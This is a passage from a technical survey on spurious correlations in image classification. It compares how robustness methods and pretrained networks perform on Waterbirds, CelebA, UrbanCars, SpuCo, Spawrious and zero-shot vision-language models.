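The proof isn't limited to linear models, but it assumes that training finds the best possible predictor. Waterbirds comes close to meeting both conditions because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto unrelated backgrounds. Real data often won't meet them, because a second, unnamed attribute may be correlated with the label, or a feature may depend on the label and attribute together.

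Schrouff and colleagues showed this with digit images that had a strip of colored noise at the top. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6% when the color depended only on the attribute, but worst-group accuracy after balancing was 0.0% when the color depended on both the attribute and the label.

Balancing can also fail when the input causes the label, as when a review's text determines whether readers find it helpful. In an experiment with Amazon reviews, joint balancing made accuracy almost the same with and without the spurious correlation, but the model lost useful information and reached only about 58%. A model trained on class-balanced data reached 65.8% when the correlation was present.

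With a balanced sample of 4,096 CelebA portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the average of 83.9%. Based on further experiments, Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other attributes also influence the result. The size of the gap is uncertain because their test set had only 400 images. Still, CelebA seems further from the ideal case than Waterbirds.

### Predicting whether a gain will transfer

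These results suggest four things to check before expecting a gain on Waterbirds to carry over to a new dataset.

Balancing should help most when the attribute is a useful shortcut for most of the training set. Simulations, a proof for linear models and the conjecture about MultiNLI support this. Comparing how common each class is at each attribute value is a better way to measure the shortcut than accuracy alone. In CelebA, knowing the gender doesn't improve the best guess of hair color at all, yet ERM still fails on blond men.

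**How easy the attribute is to learn.** Methods that balance the training data have more to correct when the attribute is clearer than the core feature, but for last-layer retraining this can be a problem. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyzed two-layer linear networks and found that the share of weight on the core feature after ERM training is

$$\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

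where $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ are the noise variances of the core and spurious features. If the core feature has nine times the noise variance of the spurious one, it gets only a tenth of the weight. A new last layer then has to amplify it, which also amplifies noise from the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues put the noise in Waterbirds at 0% for the core feature and 5% for the spurious one, which favors DFR. A medical dataset with uncertain diagnoses and an obvious hospital marker would be the opposite case. Park and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a linear classifier on Gaussian data, where worst-group error rises with reliance on spurious directions and falls with reliance on core ones.

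Making all groups the same size also makes the classes the same size, so part of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA should carry over to any dataset with a rare class, even one without a spurious correlation. That part should disappear when the classes are already equal. This prediction follows from how the methods work, not from the theorems above, and it fits DFR's large gain on CheXpert and lack of one on MetaShift without group labels. Joint balancing keeps the original class proportions, so comparing it with group subsampling on one dataset could show how much of the gain comes from equalizing the classes and how much from removing the spurious correlation.

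The guarantee for mixtures of groups is the only result here that holds for every model, but it doesn't cover shifts in attributes that weren't used to define the groups. Including every plausible attribute soon becomes impractical. With two classes, five yes-or-no attributes already produce 64 groups, which is more than the number of training images in Waterbirds that show a waterbird on land.

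## Experiments on datasets with several or altered spurious features

The standard benchmarks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a method works on one and fails on another. Several research groups have therefore built datasets in which they control the spurious features, for instance by adding a second attribute or by changing which images the rarest group contains.

### Two attributes in UrbanCars

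*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, which follows the design of Waterbirds but has two spurious attributes. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed another object, such as a fireplug or a cow, next to it.

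In the training set, each of the two attributes matches the car in 95% of the images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%, or about 20 of some 8,000. The classes are equal in size, and the validation and test sets have no spurious correlation.

Li and colleagues trained models with group DRO, group subsampling, DFR and domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each attribute value. They used each method with labels for both attributes or for only one. The accuracies below are calculated from the averages and accuracy gaps in the paper.

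| Attribute labels | Method | Average | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For selection only | ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Background | Group subsampling | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Background | DFR | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
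| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Object | Group subsampling | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Object | DFR | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Both | Group subsampling | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Both | DFR | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Both | Domain-independent | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |

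In all eight runs with one labeled attribute, accuracy rose on images where that attribute was misleading and fell on images where the other attribute was misleading. Each of the last three columns is computed from about 250 test images, so DFR's losses of three or four points could be due to chance, but group DRO's loss of 17 points and group subsampling's loss of 49 are far too large to explain that way.

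Accuracy on the images where both attributes are misleading still rose in all eight runs, though by only about two points in one of them. A paper that reported only worst-group accuracy would probably have counted every run as a success.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both results with a linear model. Each feature has a strength $s$, and an attribute is "covered" if training has made it independent of the label. The model classifies a group correctly if

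$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j>0$$

where the sums run over the uncovered attributes. Suppose the car has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. When only the object misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model is right. Covering the background removes its help, the total falls to −0.5, and the model is wrong. When both attributes mislead, covering the background raises the total from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proved that in this model covering more attributes never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of individual groups.

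The same pattern appeared when Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds that matches the label in 90% of images. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but on birds where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. These side effects are much smaller than those on UrbanCars, so their size evidently depends on the data and the method.

Methods that guess the groups face a further difficulty, because a network may learn the attributes at different times. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that after one epoch ERM's predictions matched the background labels on 82.6% of validation images and the object labels on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were between 71% and 72%. JTT with a one-epoch first stage reduced reliance on the background but did slightly worse on images with a misleading object. With a two-epoch first stage, it reduced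 reliance on the object instead, and accuracy on images with only a misleading background fell from ERM's 82.3% to 71.3%.

Part of the poor performance on UrbanCars came from inadequate tuning. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tried 16 hyperparameter combinations per method and improved on Li and colleagues' results by 23% on average. DFR reached 81.9% worst-group accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues used labels for both attributes to select models, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about labeling only one.

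### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars was designed with two spurious attributes. Li and colleagues also found an unplanned one in ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. None of the carton images in the validation set have it.

ImageNet-W tests for reliance on the watermark by adding a similar transparent one to every validation image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

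Training on images with random watermarks reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy loss from about 25 points to 6. Li and colleagues also report that changing textures or backgrounds during training increased reliance on the watermark, since its effect on accuracy for the carton class grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images. This is weak evidence that suppressing other attributes makes the watermark matter more, although ImageNet-W provides strong evidence that the watermark matters.

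### More groups and more classes

Labeling every attribute would avoid the problem in UrbanCars, but each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) uses Biased MNIST to test the effect of this growth. A model must identify the digit in a three-by-three grid, while seven attributes, such as background color and texture, each match the digit in 70% of training images. Each attribute has ten values, so labeling all seven creates at least ten million possible groups. A dataset the size of the original MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, would leave nearly all of these groups empty.

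With one attribute labeled at a time, group DRO averaged 27.2% and group reweighting 30.1%, both below ERM's 42.0%. These figures are means over groups, not worst-group accuracies. Learning from Failure, which uses no group labels, reached 56.6%. On CelebA the order was reversed, with group DRO at 88.5%, ERM at 80.3% and Learning from Failure at 77.8%.

They also used GQA, a dataset of questions about images, and divided it into groups in four ways. The scores are averages of accuracy on common and rare answers. ERM, which ignores the groups, scored 44.8%.

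| Groups based on | Number of groups | Group reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common or rare answer | 2 | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| Type of answer | 115 | 26.4% | 10.8% |
| Answer | 1,833 | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Type of answer and main concept | 133,328 | 24.2% | 19.4% |

Both methods do badly with many groups, but group DRO does worst with 115 groups, so the number of groups alone doesn't determine the result. Shrestha and colleagues ran each GQA model only once and tuned on a tenth of the data. They recommend methods that need no group labels, which seems too general given that Learning from Failure did worse than ERM on CelebA.

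Joshi and colleagues built SpuCo, a benchmark that covers a more realistic range of datasets. They trained over 5,000 models to compare ERM and eight other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars and two new datasets. SpuCoAnimals has two classes of birds and two of dogs, each with a typical background. SpuCoSun has four classes of places, such as residential or recreational, and its spurious attribute is a generated object, such as a fruit or a ball. The last column shows the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over the eight methods and calculated from the published scores.

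| Dataset | Classes | Groups | ERM, worst group | Best method, worst group | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1% | 91.6% | 6.9 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7% | 91.0% | 3.4 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8% | 84.3% | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0% | 70.1% | 13.0 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3% | 69.9% | 15.1 |

Joshi and colleagues emphasize that the gap widens with more groups. The gains over ERM also grow, from about 12 points on the standard pair to 41 on SpuCoSun, so the methods are still useful on the harder datasets, though they leave more of the problem unsolved. The three harder datasets all have classes of equal size, so class imbalance can't explain the gains there.

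The effect of the number of groups is less certain. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible, because changing the number of groups changes other things too. They also used a different pretrained network for their two new datasets. The mean gap rises by only about two points from 8 to 16 groups, and by about 1.5 without JTT. Chance could account for some of that rise, since the lowest measured accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups grows, as on NICO++. If 12 groups of 250 test images all had a true accuracy of 75%, the lowest measured accuracy would be around 70%.

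The evidence on the number of classes is weaker. Joshi and colleagues found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy had lower average accuracy when there were four classes. On SpuCoAnimals, the correlation between the two accuracies, calculated from their scores, is about −0.4 across the eight methods but +0.5 without JTT. No method's average accuracy on that dataset is more than a point below ERM's, while on SpuCoSun the methods lose between 7 and 20 points.

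Joshi and colleagues' ERM result on CelebA also helps explain the unusually high worst-group accuracy of 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues had reported earlier. Joshi and colleagues' model reached a similar 78.7%, but its average accuracy was only 83.4%, less than the 85% it could get by calling nobody blond. It must have called at least 15% of the non-blond people blond. Tuning ERM for the worst group can evidently produce high worst-group accuracy on CelebA while considerably lowering accuracy on the other groups.

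### Attributes learned early or late

One experiment in SpuCo compares two versions of SpuCoSun that differ only in the added objects. In the "fast" version, each category has one type of object, such as a golf ball for sports equipment, and the network learns the spurious attribute early. In the other version, the sports equipment may be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, and the network takes longer to learn the attribute.

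Methods that guess groups from an early model should do worse when the attribute is learned late, because that model's mistakes are then less related to the attribute. JTT's worst-group accuracy was lower in that case, at 55.8% compared with 63.5%. SPARE, which clusters the early model's outputs, dropped from 66.3% to 62.2%. But a third method, EIIL, rose from 64.4% to 65.9%. EIIL looks for the division into groups that most violates the assumption that one classifier suits all of them. The five methods with access to group labels changed by between −0.9 and +5.5 points.

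Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the guessing methods put more rare images in the majority group when the attribute was learned late. This supports their explanation, although it affected the final accuracy of only two of the three methods.

### Combinations missing from the training set

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, went further and tested on combinations that never occur in training. Their dataset has 152,064 generated images of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, with equal numbers of each breed. It has two designs, each in an easy, medium and hard version:

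- In the *one-to-one* design, each breed has its own typical background. In the hard version, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training set are in a jungle and 3% are on a beach. In the other part, the shares are 87% and 13%. All the test bulldogs are in the mountains, where the training set has dachshunds.
- In the *many-to-many* design, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share two others. The pairs of breeds swap backgrounds for the test.

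With a ResNet-50, group DRO averaged 72.6% over the six versions and ERM averaged 70.2%. CORAL, which makes the features from different parts of the training set more alike, had the highest average, 77.5%. With the smaller ResNet-18, group DRO led ERM by only 0.4 points.

However, this was a poor test of group DRO. Lynch and colleagues used the DomainBed code library, where group DRO's groups are the parts of the training set, not combinations of breed and background. Both parts have the same spurious correlation, so weighting one more heavily does little to correct it. Lynch and colleagues also chose the final versions by how badly ERM did on them, which puts ERM at a disadvantage.

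Alavi later ran group DRO on the two hard versions and measured worst-group accuracy over combinations of breed and place. Group DRO scored 80.1% on the one-to-one version, compared with 55.1% for ERM, but only 40.2% on the many-to-many version, compared with 34.1% for ERM. Differences between the training sets may explain this. The one-to-one training set shows all four breeds on the beach, so giving those images more weight trains the network to recognize breeds. The many-to-many training set has no images that break the link between a pair of breeds and its backgrounds, so group DRO has no such images to give more weight.

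### Changing who is in the rarest group

The experiments above change the attributes. In October 2025, Jo and colleagues instead kept the groups of the standard benchmarks and changed only the images in the smallest one, a kind of shift within a group that group DRO's guarantee does not cover. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set and all wore glasses in the test set. In Colored MNIST, the researchers rotated the test images of one small group by 90 degrees.

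The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the change. PDE starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest. The DFR variant uses only training images.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 65.9% (−7.2) | 90.6% → 91.7% (+1.1) | 89.3% → 59.8% (−29.5) |
| LISA | 73.3% → 42.9% (−30.4) | 89.2% → 79.1% (−10.1) | 89.3% → 60.6% (−28.7) |
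| DFR variant | 59.8% → 28.0% (−31.8) | 90.2% → 89.2% (−1.0) | 80.7% → 50.3% (−30.4) |
| PDE | 72.6% → 65.3% (−7.3) | 90.3% → 84.4% (−5.9) | 91.0% → 56.3% (−34.7) |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 73.6% → 71.8% (−1.8) | 90.8% → 93.7% (+2.9) | 90.4% → 72.1% (−18.3) |

The Waterbirds column understates the losses because Jo and colleagues corrected the labels of three mislabeled species in the altered dataset but not in the original. They reran two methods on the original split with corrected labels. Group DRO scored 94.1% and their own method 95.1%, so the true losses are 2.4 and 1.4 points. The other three methods have no such baseline. If correct labels also raised their scores on the original split by about four points, LISA would have lost 14 points, PDE 10 and the DFR variant 5.

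In these reruns, correcting the wrong labels raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points and the new method's by 4.3. Both gains are larger than the differences between many published methods on Waterbirds.

The large losses on CelebA have two possible causes. The training data contained no blond men with glasses, and hair color may also be harder to judge in those portraits. Training one model with such men and testing it on the same images would separate the two. There may also be few test images. The original test set has 180 blond men, most of them without glasses. If a tenth wear glasses, and Jo and colleagues moved none over from the other splits, each image changes the group's accuracy by more than five percentage points.

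The results also don't include an ERM score on the altered data. They show that group DRO's score can fall from 89% to 60% when the men in one group wear glasses, but not how much of group DRO's gain over ERM would be lost.

### Editing images instead of labeling groups

When labeling every group is impractical, researchers can instead edit the training images so that an attribute no longer predicts the label. Li and colleagues' method does this for attributes the user already knows about. It trains a separate last layer for each type of edit and combines these layers according to the type of change it detects in a test image. On UrbanCars, its accuracy when both attributes were misleading was within six percentage points of its average accuracy.

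Alavi's method, PEEL, tries to find the edits automatically. It proposes changes such as a new background, keeps those that alter the model's output much more than irrelevant edits do, and checks a sample to see that they preserve the label. It then retrains on the edited images. PEEL uses no group labels for training or model selection, and Alavi used the model from the last epoch.

One version of PEEL makes exact edits with the same operations used to build the benchmark. Another uses an image generator to make the edits. The table compares their worst-group accuracy with that of other methods in the same paper. ShortcutProbe also doesn't use group labels. The Spawrious columns are for the two hard versions of that dataset.

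| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| ShortcutProbe | No | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| PEEL, exact edits | No | 93.5% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | No | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| JTT | Yes | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
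| Group DRO | Yes | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | Yes | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

Group DRO and DFR improved on ERM on all five datasets, so their gains transferred, although the gains shrank to between 6 and 10 points on the many-to-many version of Spawrious. ShortcutProbe gained 11 to 69 points on the first three datasets but did not improve on ERM on Spawrious. JTT fell below ERM on Spawrious, but Alavi used the same optimizer for every method, and JTT is known to need unusual settings.

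PEEL with generated edits beat ERM on every dataset except CelebA, where the attribute is gender. In one CelebA run, the final check rejected the edit that changed gender directly and left an edit involving beards. In the other two runs, PEEL kept no edits. On the other datasets, generated edits often failed to change the attribute, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones switched the background.

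Resistance to one attribute did not carry over to others. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial attributes and covered four of them exactly. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Of the 15 groups of this kind, 11 got significantly worse and none improved significantly. This is the UrbanCars result on a larger scale, and a reason not to treat success on one named attribute as general robustness.

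### Synthetic images and new methods

A comparison across benchmarks, like that of Bell and colleagues, can't show which property of the data makes a method fail. Comparisons between datasets in SpuCo have the same limitation. Comparing the two versions of SpuCoSun, or the UrbanCars runs with one label and with two, comes much closer to identifying a cause because little else differs between the versions or the runs.

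This control comes from pasting together or generating most of the images, which can make an attribute unusually easy to remove. PEEL's results on Waterbirds give some idea of how much this helps. The method scores 93.5% with the benchmark's own editing operations and 80.0% when it has to generate the edits, as it would with ordinary photographs.

Three of the six papers that ran these experiments also propose a method, and each reports that its own method does best on the problem the paper describes. There is less reason to suspect favoritism in their results for older methods, but those results can still depend on how much the methods were tuned. On UrbanCars, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 20.0% in Alavi's paper, at most 28.4% in Li and colleagues' and 56.8% in Joshi and colleagues'. As on Waterbirds, the size of a gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The finding that labeling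 only one attribute does harm is easier to trust, because it held for four different methods and Alavi found the same effect on other images.

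## How much of the score comes from the pretrained model

Nearly every score on Waterbirds and CelebA comes from a network pretrained on other images. This is usually a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which Park and colleagues still used in late 2025. A stronger pretrained network raises worst-group accuracy, so a method tested on a newer network can look better than it is.

A weaker pretrained model can also make a method look worse. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) presents a method that corrects a classifier without retraining it, and lists its 63.8% on Waterbirds beside DFR's published 92.9%. As the paper notes, its own model is a ResNet-18 and DFR's is a ResNet-50. The ERM baselines are already 29 points apart (45.9% and 74.9%), and each method gained about 18 points over its own baseline. CelebA is a much better guide to how the methods compare, because both used a ResNet-50.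 There, the new method gained 10 points and DFR gained 41.

### ERM on a stronger network

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the network from that of the training method. They trained each network with ERM or a robustness method, then refitted its last layer on group-balanced validation data, as DFR does. With a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% and left group DRO's at about 90%. After refitting, the robustness methods beat ERM by at most one or two points on any of the six datasets.

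Izmailov and colleagues then kept ERM and changed the network. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22K collection, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. They also tested a smaller ConvNeXt on FMOW, a set of satellite images grouped by world region, where the task is to identify land use. It reached 50.6%, compared with 47.6% for the best entry on FMOW's public leaderboard. All three results beat the best the researchers could find in the literature.

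The original DFR also trained on validation images and scored 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA with a ResNet-50, so the stronger network probably accounts for about four points on each dataset.

Across 78 models on each of the two standard datasets, ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicted worst-group accuracy after refitting. Ordinary accuracy means the ERM model's average accuracy on the training set's mix of groups. The table gives the slope of the fitted line, which is the change in worst-group accuracy per one-point change in ordinary accuracy, and $r^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains.

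| Dataset | Slope | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| FMOW | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The X-ray score is the area under the ROC curve in the worst group, not accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting often didn't improve the X-ray models, perhaps because they already weighted their features well.

Without refitting, worst-group accuracy tracks average accuracy less closely. Many of the Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy before refitting (51%) came from a ResNet-101 with lower average accuracy than the largest ConvNeXt. A better network seems to have better features, but ERM still combines them badly.

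### What the network knows before training

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted only a last layer to the pretrained features, without training the rest of the model on the dataset. An ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 88.2% this way, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22K reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it, which isn't very surprising, since ImageNet-22K has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features.

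Worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends less on the starting network. The next table shows worst-group accuracy after refitting for ResNet-50s that started from different weights. The self-supervised networks learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, using three different methods.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 86% | 28% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 94% | 88% | 44% |
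| ImageNet, self-supervised | 85–89% | 87–89% | 40–45% |

Pretraining with labels raises the score by 38 points on Waterbirds and by two on CelebA. This is probably because CelebA has enough portraits for a network to learn what blond hair looks like, while Waterbirds has too few pictures for it to learn what birds look like. A method that helps a network learn better features from scratch would therefore be unlikely to show an improvement on Waterbirds in the usual set-up.

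### The choice of pretraining data

SubpopBench also compares pretraining datasets. The figures below are all for the vision transformer ViT-B, with models selected using group labels. SWAG is a collection of 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags. CLIP learns from images paired with captions.

| Pretraining | Images | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: DFR | Gain | CheXpert: ERM | CheXpert: DFR | Gain |
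|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2% | 80.4% | +29.2 | 40.4% | 70.1% | +29.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% | 87.2% | +17.3 | 47.5% | 69.1% | +21.6 |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 87.5% | +4.8 | 48.7% | 72.5% | +23.8 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 400 million | 40.4% | 78.2% | +37.8 | 42.2% | 68.8% | +26.6 |
| CLIP (LAION) | 2.3 billion | 39.6% | 75.5% | +35.9 | 49.2% | 69.1% | +19.9 |

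Replacing ImageNet-1K pretraining with SWAG raises ERM's score on Waterbirds by 31.5 points, more than DFR adds to the ImageNet-1K network, and shrinks DFR's gain from 29 points to 5. DFR would therefore look like a minor improvement if tested only on the SWAG network, but essential if tested only on a CLIP network. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, DFR's gain stays between 20 and 30 points across the pretrained networks, presumably because a network learns little about X-rays from any of these pretraining datasets.

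The benchmark's stated conclusion is that larger and more diverse pretraining datasets improve worst-group accuracy. This fits the first three rows but not the CLIP networks, which did worst on Waterbirds despite pretraining on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains. The kind of pretraining evidently matters as well as the amount. The conclusion is also weakly supported for ResNets, where moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K lowered ERM's score on Waterbirds by two points when group labels were used for model selection and raised it by 7.5 points when they weren't.

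The score also depends on the network's size and how the image is cropped. *A^2* (2026) reports Waterbirds scores for DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, on center-cropped images. The smallest version (21 million parameters) reached 78.7% and the largest (1.1 billion) reached 94.9%. With the small version, the center crop scored six points higher than the full image, while random crops scored only 32.4%. The birds in Waterbirds tend to be in the middle of the frame, so a center crop removes much of the misleading background without any robustness method. The paper's method for finding the bird reached 95.3%, 0.4 points higher than center cropping with the same large network.

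### Models that classify without training on the dataset

CLIP can also classify images without any training on Waterbirds or CelebA, which is called *zero-shot* classification. It turns the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", into vectors, then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Since this doesn't use the Waterbirds training set, any reliance on the background must come from pretraining rather than from the 95% correlation in that set.

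In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) reported, without giving figures, that CLIP's accuracy did not drop for CelebA's blond men, so they left the dataset out of their experiments. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) later measured zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 72.8%, compared with an average of 87.6%.

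These results may be compatible, because the worst group need not be blond men. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (*SpurLens*, 2025) asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, whether the person in each CelebA portrait had blond hair. It was correct for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, but for only 81.7% of non-blond men and 74.8% of non-blond women. Hosseini and colleagues took the result for blond men as a sign that the gap no longer means much. But by the benchmark's definition, the worst-group accuracy is 74.8%, well below what DFR gets with a ResNet-50. Qwen2-VL appears to answer "blond" too readily, and more so for women.

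Some of those errors probably come from the dataset rather than the model. Hosseini and colleagues point out that CelebA's labels are noisy and that, in many cases where Qwen2-VL disagrees with them, a person can't tell the hair color either. If so, even a model that recognized hair color as well as the photos allow would score below 100%, though nobody has measured how far below.

The gaps are larger on Waterbirds. The table's zero-shot results for two versions of CLIP come from Yang, Nushi and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues reported the results for the three question-answering models, which were given the definition of a waterbird in the prompt.

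| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 44.9% | 91.6% | 59.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.3% | 90.2% | 55.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen | 96.0% | 64.0% | 94.6% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 77.4% | 59.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama | 70.9% | 39.0% | 94.3% | 79.9% |

Hosseini and colleagues argue that Waterbirds is a poor test for such models. Its pasted pictures are unlike most pretraining images, so a model may fail because they look odd rather than because of a spurious correlation. This concern is reasonable for overall accuracy but explains the gaps between groups less well, since all four groups consist of pasted birds, yet all five models do worse on the mismatched background in both classes. A songbird in the middle of an ocean may look odder than one in a forest, so pasting could still account for some of the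 difference. Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gaps as a clear sign of remaining spurious correlations.

The table also shows a problem with using worst-group accuracy for zero-shot models. The larger CLIP model and LLaVA correctly classify barely more than half of the waterbirds even on water, so they favor the answer "landbird" regardless of background. Llama favors "waterbird". Worst-group accuracy combines this preference with reliance on the background, and a different prompt or threshold could change the preference without changing how much the model relies on the background.

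### Gaps on ordinary photographs

To avoid the problem of pasted images, Hosseini and colleagues looked for spurious cues in ordinary photographs. Their method, SpurLens, uses GPT-4 to list things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant, and an object detector to rank the photographs by how clearly each cue is present. It then compares how often a model recognizes the object in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs.

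On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of objects with the strongest cue present and 67.6% without it. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model in the study, recognized 96.9% with the cue and 86.4% without it. Cues also led models to report objects that weren't there. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 6.8% of COCO photographs with the cue and 0.3% without it. Telling models in the prompt which cue to ignore didn't solve the problem.

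These gaps are somewhat inflated, because Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue that produced the largest gap for each object. Photographs without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller object. But Hosseini and colleagues compared the gaps with a random baseline and found them statistically significant. A multimodal model's high score on CelebA or Waterbirds, for instance on blond men in CelebA, is therefore no evidence that the model has stopped using context.

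### Training on birds with random backgrounds

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tried to remove the background from the pretrained features themselves. They observed that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background. Averaging the vectors of one bird on many random backgrounds should therefore preserve the bird and blur everything else:

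$$\mathbf a\ \propto\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(\text{bird on background }k)\ \approx\ \mathbf v_{\text{bird}}+\text{an average background}$$

Their method, BAP (Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training), computes this average $\mathbf a$ for each cutout and then trains the network to output that vector for the same bird on any background. They then freeze the network and fit an ordinary linear classifier to Waterbirds.

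*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* tested two versions of Waterbirds. One has the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background, and the other has no birds on mismatched backgrounds in training or validation, so group-based methods have no minority-group examples to learn from. Without those examples in training, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%.

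BAP trains on thousands of extra bird pictures, so Zaazou and Thomas added a control trained on the same composite images with the same amount of computing. The control learned to predict the bird's class directly, using labels that BAP did not have. SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same type as CLIP.

| Training on Waterbirds | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
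| Linear classifier only | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| DFR | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Control with the same extra data | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

On the 100% version with CLIP, BAP gains 67 points, but the control gains 47 without BAP's way of using the data, which therefore adds about 20. With SigLIP 2, the control gains 55 points and BAP adds another 16. These are still substantial advantages, and on the 95% version BAP performs about as well as DFR, which needs group labels.

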